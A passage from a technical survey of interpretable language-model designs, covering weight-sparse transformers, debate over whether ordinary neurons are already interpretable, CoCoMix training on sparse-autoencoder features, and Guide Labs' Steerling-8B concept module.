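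### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's design restricts the connections instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights held at exactly zero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. In those models, a neuron reads from about two channels of the residual stream, compared with 2,000 in an ordinary model. The researchers also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

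This rule makes it hard for features to share channels. If a feature is spread over 50 channels, each neuron that uses it needs 50 non-zero weights to read it, and the model has too few for that. Gao and colleagues also added two components to handle work that would otherwise have used up the model's few connections: a full table of which token tends to follow which, and a learned sink score for each attention head, like those in gpt-oss.

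They tested the result on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still perform the task, replacing everything else with its average activation over ordinary text. The search stopped at a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right answer.

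The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely:

1. The embeddings of the two kinds of quotation mark write to channels of the residual stream.
2. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron as its key, so it finds the opening mark and skips the text in between. It uses the output of the second neuron as its value, and so copies the type of mark to the end of the string.
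4. The model predicts the same type of mark.

These few connections can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails at it when the researchers remove them. Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It counts open brackets by averaging over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the count and cause mistakes. The researchers tested long lists and found these mistakes. Correctly predicting an unknown failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples it came from.

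Across the 20 tasks, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on ordinary text. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. With equal computation, the weight-sparse model would perform much worse. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even in the small models, some neurons on the harder tasks still mixed several concepts.

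Since this method is too inefficient for building frontier models, the researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, small learned maps that convert one model's activations into the other's after each step of the computation. Training favoured bridges that let a computation start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the output. The researchers could then alter a readable channel in the sparse model, use a bridge to convert that change into one in the ordinary model, and shift the ordinary model's output as intended. They describe these results as preliminary. As with attribution graphs, the sparse model may also reach the same output as the ordinary model through a different computation.

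*Sparse Transformer* (2026) puts the limit on activations, using the same TopK rule as TopK SAEs. A language model described what each of 100 random neurons responded to, then used the description to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Average accuracy was 0.866, 43 per cent higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies about 0.61 for the ordinary model, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the improvement is larger than it sounds. Neurons in the sparse model responded to mentions of loud sounds, verbs of planning, and the moral at the end of a story, among other things.

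### Cammarata's reading of the classic evidence

Both lines of work start from the belief that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, helped establish that belief while at OpenAI but rejected it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence, most of which came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network.

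The main evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons. He adds that he and Olah never published or saw another circuit of this kind, and that as far as he knows, nobody else has published one.

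The network's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools for examining the later layers and faults in the architecture that kept those layers from learning well. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added newer improvements that designers had introduced only to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

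Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This experiment is more informative because the two accounts predict different results. If a network combines unrelated features in the same neurons when it runs out of capacity, many neurons in the small versions should respond to unrelated things. Cammarata reports that the small versions' neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to cars of all kinds, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

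Image recognition may be an easy test, however. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and its last layer has 1,024 channels, so features have little need to share channels. Some work on the original network also points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers and found curve detectors that studies of single neurons had missed, along with some mixed neurons that the SAEs could split into cleaner parts. But curves vary continuously in orientation, so a curve that falls between two detectors could easily activate both without unrelated features sharing neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, the principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most) explained more than neurons did and were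 easier for people to understand. AlexNet may be another old architecture with mixed neurons.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata makes a bolder but less secure claim about language models, which matter more for design. A neuron in a modern feed-forward layer can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Earlier results were much worse. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were judged interpretable. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

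Newer models and better tools may explain much of this difference, but so may the definition of a single job. Cammarata says the figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what the judge counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the ship *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these weaker responses as offshoots of the neuron's main job and thinks they grow during training. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Looking only at strong activations, he estimates from small samples that the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

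According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks that a famous neuron for cats and cars was really detecting a V shape that both share. An explanation like this needs a test it could fail, because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things. One such test is to show the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals, and Neel Nanda said the work was interesting but did not much change the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

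Hilton's figure is consistent with Cammarata's 90 per cent. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so even 2 to 4 per cent is 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody can explain. Knowing what each neuron responds to also falls far short of knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

### Further tests of neurons in language models

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and made more careful claims. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the experts the router selected and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, although they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

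Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons by giving the descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, which is rarely close to the neuron's subject. A harder test used new text written from the description alone, and some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such text.

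The wider comparison in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes the sparsity result look less striking. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. Across 23 open models, with the same 2.9 per cent allowance, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups.

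None of this makes any single neuron harder to interpret. A model with more neurons can divide its concepts more finely and then use more of them at a time. But 286,000 active neurons per token make a whole computation hard to read, and that matters more to the case for sparse architectures than the percentage of neurons that represent a single concept.

Part of the older pessimism about interpreting neurons may come from examining their inputs rather than their outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a text about the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but in both texts the neuron correctly makes the token "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in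 about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *NeuronScope*, an automated system from January 2026 that treats many neurons as polysemantic, defines the term by a neuron's inputs, and the "John" neuron is polysemantic by that definition.

Groups of neurons can also form compact circuits in ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those found by SAEs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that control a prediction. One group of six neurons handles the choice of the article "an". Removing it greatly changed the model's predictions, with a median divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. The divergence was only 0.053 when the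 model kept those six neurons, plus four that are always active, and lost every other feed-forward neuron in the same six layers. For many prompts the search found no such group, either because it missed one or because the computation is spread out.

### Crowding in the residual stream

Even if nearly every feed-forward neuron does have one job, superposition would remain, because the neurons still have to communicate through the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and each writes its own fixed vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 vectors per dimension. Many of these vectors probably mean much the same thing, since several neurons can promote "John", but the model also has to distinguish about 128,000 tokens in the same space, so far more than 4,096 distinct things must share it.

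Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues, in part, that if features interfered with each other at every step of the computation, the errors would swamp the signal. The need for compression is also much greater in the stream, which is narrower than the feed-forward layers. Her view fits well with the spurious connections that Turner and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also fits the toy model, whose shared layer had no neurons.

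If Linsefors is right, SoLU targeted the wrong part of the model, because it acts only on the neurons and does not reduce superposition in the residual stream. Weight sparsity acts on both by limiting how many channels a neuron or attention head can read from and write to.

### What the designs are worth if neurons are already clean

SoLU would lose nearly all of its justification, since more readable neurons were its only advertised benefit. Its results still count against the view that superposition in neurons is rare. Before the normalisation step was added, suppressing weak and spread-out activations hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. This suggests the model was using those activations, unless the change merely made training harder. Researchers could help settle the question fairly cheaply by running the 2026 methods on small models Nanda has released,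 some with SoLU and similar ones with an ordinary activation function. If the ordinary neurons scored as high as the SoLU ones, the 2022 difference between 35 and 60 per cent would mostly reflect how quickly people could guess what a neuron responded to.

The main result for weight-sparse transformers, the 16-fold difference in circuit size that Gao and colleagues measured, doesn't depend on superposition. But a designer has to justify using 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary models, whose neurons people can increasingly read and already use for some practical work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used ordinary neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Detection was usually less accurate than with trained classifiers but better than with keyword search, and steering worked about as well as with trained methods.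 Weight sparsity still offers a complete circuit with few enough connections for a person to check every one, which these neurons don't. That is useful in a small research model, but it probably doesn't justify building a large weight-sparse model.

Cammarata's retrained network similarly weakens the case for special architectures. If fixing the training of deep layers also makes neurons readable, then a sparse design should be compared with the best ordinary network available, not an old or badly trained one. But his experiment is also some of the clearest evidence that architecture affects how readable a network is, since he kept the size and the data the same. Nobody chose those changes for their effect on interpretability, so the next improvement in training may not have the same effect.

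## Training a model to predict features found by a sparse autoencoder

SoLU and weight sparsity restrict how a model stores its features, but training still determines what those features are. CoCoMix, short for Continuous Concept Mixing, specifies the features as well. It trains a new model to predict features that an SAE found in an older one, then feeds the predictions back into the new model's computation. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) say they believe this is the first use of SAEs in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

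### How the features enter the new model

The method has five steps:

1. GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, reads the training text. An existing SAE with 32,768 latents rewrites the activations halfway through GPT-2's 12 layers, keeping the 32 most active latents at each token.
2. An attribution score estimates how strongly each latent affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The four latents with the highest scores become the labels for that position.
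3. The new model predicts these labels from its own residual stream. A linear layer, placed after layer 6 of 24 in the two larger models, turns the vector $h_t$ into a list $z_t$ with one score for every latent.
4. The model keeps only the largest of these scores, and a learned matrix compresses them into a vector $\hat{c}_t$ as wide as the stream.
5. The model inserts this vector into the sequence, so the remaining layers process $h_1, \hat{c}_1, h_2, \hat{c}_2$ and so on. Attention can then read the predicted features as if they were an extra token.

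The attribution score in step 2 is

$$a_t = c_t^{\mathrm{pre}} \odot \nabla_{c_t}\left[-\log f_{\mathrm{GPT}}(x_{t+1} \mid D(c_t), h_{<t})\right].$$

Here $c_t^{\mathrm{pre}}$ holds the latents' values before the SAE drops the small ones, $D$ is the SAE's decoder, and $f_{\mathrm{GPT}}$ stands for GPT-2's remaining layers. The gradient measures how GPT-2's loss on the token that actually comes next, $x_{t+1}$, would respond to a small change in each latent. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". At "is", a latent for capital cities has a value of 3 and a gradient of size 0.4, so its influence is 1.2. A latent for formal prose has a value of 5 but a gradient of only 0.05, which gives 0.25. The capital-city latent makes the better label even though it is less active. (Read literally, the formula ranks highest the latents whose growth would make the correct token less likely.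 Tack and colleagues describe the score as a measure of influence, so the sign may be a slip of notation.)

The training loss adds the prediction of the labels to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[-\log f(x_{t+1} \mid h_{\le t}, \hat{c}_{\le t}) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{i \in I_t} \mathrm{CE}(z_t, i)\right].$$

$I_t$ is the set of four labels, $\mathrm{CE}(z_t,i)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the new model assigns to latent $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The probabilities of the four labels can sum to at most 1, so their average loss can't fall below $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats. After training, the new model runs without GPT-2 or the SAE.

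### Fewer tokens but more computation

Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages chosen to match GPT-2's training data. The largest CoCoMix model needed about 43 billion fewer tokens (21.5 per cent) than an ordinary model to reach the same validation loss. The labels used to train it came from a model one eleventh of its size.

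In the largest model, CoCoMix reaches the same loss with 21.5 per cent fewer tokens but would need roughly 30 per cent more computation, not counting the computation needed to make the labels. The researchers widened the ordinary models to match the number of active parameters, but CoCoMix inserts a vector after every token, which doubles the length of the sequence in the remaining layers (18 of the 24 in the largest model). Counting the matrix multiplications implied by the published layer sizes gives about 65 per cent more computation per token than in the ordinary model. The increase is only about 17 per cent in the smallest model, where a large part of the computation goes into scoring the vocabulary. CoCoMix at the larger size therefore suits someone short of text rather than computing power.

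### The comparison with distillation

Since the labels come from GPT-2, some of the gain could be knowledge passed on from that model. Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with *knowledge distillation*, which trains the new model both to predict the next token and to match GPT-2's probabilities for it. The table gives results after training on 20 billion tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests.

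| Parameters | Training | Perplexity, OpenWebText | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | Ordinary | 25.3 | 107.6 | 42.7% |
| | Distillation | 25.2 | 99.3 | 42.8% |
| | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 99.1 | 42.9% |
| 386 million | Ordinary | 16.3 | 26.3 | 46.8% |
| | Distillation | 16.4 | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 19.3 | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | Ordinary | 14.3 | 16.6 | 48.7% |
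| | Distillation | 14.2 | 16.6 | 49.1% |
| | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 15.4 | 49.7% |

On OpenWebText, CoCoMix lowered the loss by 0.024 to 0.028 nats, and the improvement did not shrink as the models grew. Distillation changed the loss by less than 0.01 nats in either direction. The other results were less consistent. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, CoCoMix and distillation tied at the two larger sizes. In the largest model, three fifths of the gain in accuracy came from WinoGrande, the pronoun test, where the ordinary model scored 50.0 per cent, the same as guessing.

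Distillation is also a fairly weak baseline here, because GPT-2 is smaller than two of the three new models, and matching its output pulls a better model towards GPT-2's mistakes. Tack and colleagues saw distilled models fall behind ordinary ones partway through training, especially on mathematical text unlike anything GPT-2 had specialised in. Labels from the middle of GPT-2 don't force the new model to copy GPT-2's final probabilities, which may be why CoCoMix avoided this problem. But many ways of encoding GPT-2's activations would have that advantage, with or without an SAE.

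### What the ablations separate

Tack and colleagues ran most of their ablations on the 69-million-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens. Training the model to predict the labels without inserting the compressed vector improved it modestly. Inserting the vector without training the model to predict labels had little effect. Doing both worked best, so extra parameters or computation probably don't explain the gain at this size. CoCoMix also beat a model with *pause tokens*, learned vectors inserted after every token that give the model more computation but no new information. Adding the compressed vector to the stream also helped, but less than inserting it as a separate position.

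Training the model to predict latents with the highest attribution scores was 17.5 per cent more token-efficient than training it to predict the most active ones. Performance got worse when the researchers trained the new model to reproduce GPT-2's raw activation vector instead of predicting SAE latents. They suggest that the SAE isolates meaningful concepts, while the full vector includes noise.

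This raw-activation test comes closest to measuring what the SAE contributes, but it changed several things at once. It replaced a choice among labels with a continuous error, used a two-layer prediction network instead of a single linear layer, and required the new model to reproduce everything in the vector. It also removed the attribution score, which matters because that score depends on the token that actually follows "is", while GPT-2's activation at "is" depends only on the text up to that point. The label for capital cities therefore contains some information about the next token, "Paris".

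No information leaks during prediction, because the new model still has to infer the label from earlier text. But the concept loss becomes partly a coarser version of next-token prediction. This could explain why choosing latents by attribution beat choosing them by activation, even if the latents are not GPT-2's real units.

### Whether the features have to be real

CoCoMix's stated rationale is that SAEs isolate the core concepts behind a model's predictions. A weaker assumption would explain the lower loss equally well, namely that GPT-2's activations contain useful information that is easier to learn when they are divided into discrete labels. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the source of the labels.

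| Source of the labels | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same SAE, with labels taken from unrelated positions | The content of the labels doesn't matter |
| A random encoder of the same size | Any sparse code for GPT-2's activations is enough |
| An SAE trained from another random seed | The gain doesn't depend on one particular dictionary |
| Single entries of GPT-2's activation vector | The SAE is unnecessary |

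The random encoder would be the most informative control, because it removes only the learned features and keeps the information from GPT-2, the discrete labels and the attribution score. Computing the score requires a decoder, which researchers can train while holding the encoder fixed, as Korznikov and colleagues did in one of their tests. Renumbering the SAE's latents would not be a useful control, because the new model learns what each number stands for from scratch.

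The 2025 paper reports none of these four controls, only the raw-activation test with its different loss. A second SAE seed would be the easiest to add. In the TopK SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, fewer than half of the latents recurred between seeds. An equal gain with the second seed would therefore show that most of the specific labels are replaceable. It would not show that the features are unreal, since different SAEs may find different real features.

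Related experiments give conflicting hints about the random encoder. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) trained students on random projections of a teacher's hidden layers, which people can't interpret. One task was sparse parity, in which the student must decide whether an odd number of $k$ relevant bits equal 1, without being told which of the $d$ input bits are relevant. In theory, the student needs about $2^{O(k)}$ examples times a polynomial in $d$, whereas ordinary distillation needs at least on the order of $d^{\,k-1}$. So a teacher's intermediate activations can be a good training signal without any dictionary of features.

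*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), by contrast, found that a trained SAE encoder helped a model that takes SAE features as input and scores answers by how well they match human preferences. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size cut the model's overall score from 73.6 to 68.4. Scoring answers is very different from pretraining, but the result gives some reason to expect that CoCoMix would lose part of its gain with random features.

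### Predicting concepts without an SAE

Tack and colleagues suggested that a future model might learn its concepts during pretraining instead of taking them from another model. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a model, ConceptLM, in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. It averages its own vectors over each group of four tokens and learns a set of codes that approximate these averages, without anyone having to interpret the codes. Extra layers predict the next average as a weighted mixture of codes and add the prediction to the residual stream.

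A version of ConceptLM with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 14.40 on OpenWebText, compared with 14.94 for an ordinary model of about the same size. ContextLM, a related design without an explicit set of codes, reached 14.60, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the codes. In a smaller model, Liu and colleagues kept ConceptLM's architecture and removed only the losses for learning and predicting codes. Average accuracy on nine tests fell from 40.3 to 39.6 per cent. Most of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from layers that process text in larger chunks.

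*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied the idea to a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model reached the final pretraining loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, after 51.3 per cent of the tokens. But it was larger than OLMo-3-7B and had new connections between layers. It came close to the training loss of an ordinary model of its own size using 85 per cent of that model's computation. This gain is smaller, but it is a saving in computation, unlike CoCoMix's headline figure.

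These models show that training on abstract targets can help even when no interpretability tool supplies the targets. Comparing them with CoCoMix can't establish whether an SAE would supply better ones, because they differ from CoCoMix in both how they form concepts and the surrounding architecture.

In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) used concepts made from synonyms rather than SAE latents, and they included a shuffled control. They further trained nine existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding different words for the same meaning, such as "safety" and "protection". In the control, they gave each selected word the synonyms of an unrelated one. The real synonyms led to clearly better scores on science questions than the shuffled ones in seven of the nine models, so the content of the concepts mattered.

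When Zheng and Shani put the same extra weight only on the observed word, not its synonyms, the models did about as well on downstream tests, which also weakens the case for concepts. CoCoMix needs a similar check because its labels also contain information about the next token. One could replace the SAE latents with arbitrary groups of tokens and train the model to predict which group the next token belongs to.

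### Reading and steering the predictions

Besides aiming for lower loss, CoCoMix lets a person read or change the score that the model computes for every SAE latent. Tack and colleagues gave the 386-million-parameter CoCoMix model a prompt about the best platform for buying tickets and raised the score of a latent related to website addresses. The model then named Ticketmaster.com. Raising the same latent in GPT-2 also produced web addresses, so the CoCoMix model had learned to use this latent in much the same way.

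The paper illustrates steering with a few latents but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The scores also don't fully describe the new model's reasoning. The ordinary residual stream continues alongside the inserted vectors, so later layers can represent websites there even if the website score is zero. In the same model, 5.8 per cent of latents had almost no weight in the matrix that compresses the scores, so a high score for one of them hardly affects the output.

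Other work uses SAE features in training without changing the architecture. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to guide instruction tuning with less data, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses them to identify what a dataset teaches a model. The second paper groups latents into clusters because a large SAE can split one behaviour into several narrow latents. CoCoMix instead treats each latent as a separate label and divides probability among them, so two latents for nearly the same thing would count as different answers.

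An experiment in *SAE-Audit* (2026) suggests that more readable features do not necessarily carry more useful information. It used a language model's activations to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. SAE latents detected 58 attributes from expert annotations reasonably well, compared with 19 for an untrained random dictionary of the same size. Yet *SAE-Audit* describes the SAE-based classifier only as "at least as accurate" as the one based on the random dictionary at predicting whether a trial would be completed. If CoCoMix behaves similarly, random labels could preserve much of the reduction in loss while giving people far fewer features they can understand.

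## Steerling-8B, a model with named concepts built in

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, starts from a list of 33,732 concepts that the company compiled and named before training, whereas CoCoMix trains a model on the features an SAE finds. Guide Labs' February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that any token the model generates can be traced to the input, to concepts people understand and to the model's training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Of the seven cases, the model rests on the strongest assumption, that the names people give to topics can describe working parts of a language model.

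### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The design goes back to the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. One part of such a model might score a photo of a bird for "red breast" and "short beak", and a second part would predict the species from those scores alone.

The scores can carry more information than their names describe, a problem called *leakage*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes Steerling-8B, gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Suppose the score is 0.91 for texts about men's matches and 0.94 for texts about women's. A reader would correctly conclude that both texts are about sport, but the second part of the model could use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". Changing the score would still change the output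 by the expected amount, so an intervention can confirm the arithmetic without revealing that the score also encodes gender.

Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training the second part on correct labels instead of predicted scores. A language model can't rely on this alone, because it has no correct labels when it generates text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a second channel for whatever the named concepts leave out, and Steerling-8B has one too.

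### How Atlas produced the concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a language model's training text, so it built a labelling system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 6.6 million documents in 44 million short chunks and wrote tags for each chunk. This produced about 14 million different tags.
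2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, putting "missing dog" together with "missing pet incident", for example. Mistral scored each group for coherence, which eliminated about 17,000, and named the rest. After merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had about 33,600 concepts, to which it added some 130 labels for things like tone.
3. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million chunks how to assign the concepts, and then labelled the whole training text of more than a trillion tokens.

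The labels became less accurate at each step. On a scale from 1 to 5, Mistral rated the original tags' relevance to their chunk at 3.62 on average, the concepts' at 3.50, and the smaller model's labels' at 2.94. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and 2 means the connection is tangential. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples.

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in the chunks with that label. The words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of ratings and were incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or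 less.

This is good evidence that Atlas doesn't just attach fluent names to meaningless clusters. But Mistral had an advantage, because it had named the clusters using 50 to 100 of their tags, while the people saw only the word lists. The study also compared names with text and didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that the model's own score for a concept matches the name.

### The concept module

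Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens over several rounds, one block of 64 tokens at a time. Its *backbone* is a stack of 32 transformer layers. The concept module sits between the last layer and the matrix that turns a vector into token scores.

The module takes the backbone's final vector $h$ and computes a score between 0 and 1 for every known concept. It does the same for 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which have no names in advance and whose meaning depends on training. Each concept also has a learned vector. The module then divides $h$ into three parts:

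$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the score and vector of known concept $i$, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of unknown concept $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the *residual*, which contains everything the concepts miss. In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and 128 unknown ones count at each position. If $W_y$ is the output matrix's row for token $y$, each part adds its dot product with $W_y$ to that token's score:

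$$\mathrm{score}(y) = a + b + c, \qquad a = W_y \cdot \hat{k}, \quad b = W_y \cdot \hat{u}, \quad c = W_y \cdot \varepsilon.$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 2) and the row for the token "goal" is (2, 1), the token's score is 8.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football", with score 0.9 and vector (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Injuries", with score 0.5 and vector (0.4, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
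| Unknown concepts | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.7 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting masked tokens. The concept loss compares the known scores with Atlas's labels. Those labels apply to a whole chunk, so the model combines the scores of single tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1$, or about 0.93. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts leave out. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts.

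To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaced the predicted scores with Atlas's labels, always at the start of training and about half the time later in pretraining. It phased this out during mid-training, which added 150 billion tokens to the main run's 1.2 trillion.

### What the exact split explains

The split is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as whatever the other two parts leave out of $h$. Suppose the module had given "Football" a score of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Its contribution would drop from 3.6 to 0.4, the residual's would rise from 1.7 to 4.9, and the total would still be 8.0. Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix that the three parts always add up to $h$. So in normal use the concept scores have no effect on the prediction, and random concepts would give an equally exact split. Editing a score changes the output only if the residual is kept at its old value.

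A LessWrong user raised a similar concern in a post also called *Steerling-8B*, arguing that the concept loss could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The algebra supports this argument for the finished model's ordinary predictions. However, training does put some pressure on the concepts to be useful. Guide Labs randomly drops part of the residual, at a rate of 10 per cent in pretraining and 30 per cent in mid-training, and the concepts then have to contribute more to the prediction.

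Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary models also allow exact splits, because the residual stream is a sum. An SAE on the last layer would give a split of the same form as Steerling's, with the SAE's reconstruction error as the residual. Steerling-8B adds a set of names that Guide Labs chose beforehand and trained the scores to match.

Guide Labs trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, every prediction has to go through the concepts. This model's loss was clearly higher throughout, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, was about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over chance by nearly half. The model without the residual still had all its unknown concepts, so one with only named concepts would probably have done worse.

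Guide Labs kept the residual because of this result. Its software page describes the residual as a small correction term, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect.

Even if the residual were zero, the split would explain only the last step. When the model answers "Paris", the module might attribute the answer to a concept for European capitals, but that doesn't explain how the 32 layers before it connected France with Paris. No later layer uses the concepts, whereas CoCoMix feeds its predicted features back into the model partway through. With a weight-sparse transformer, researchers can explain the intermediate computation, but only in very small models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the split's limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

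To trace an output to the training data, Guide Labs converts part of the output into a vector and searches for training passages with similar vectors. The paper says that similarity doesn't establish that those passages caused the output, so the tracing also shows less than the announcement suggests.

### How much passes through the named concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Guide Labs uses *concept contribution*. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are again what the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual add to a token's score, this is

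$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}.$$

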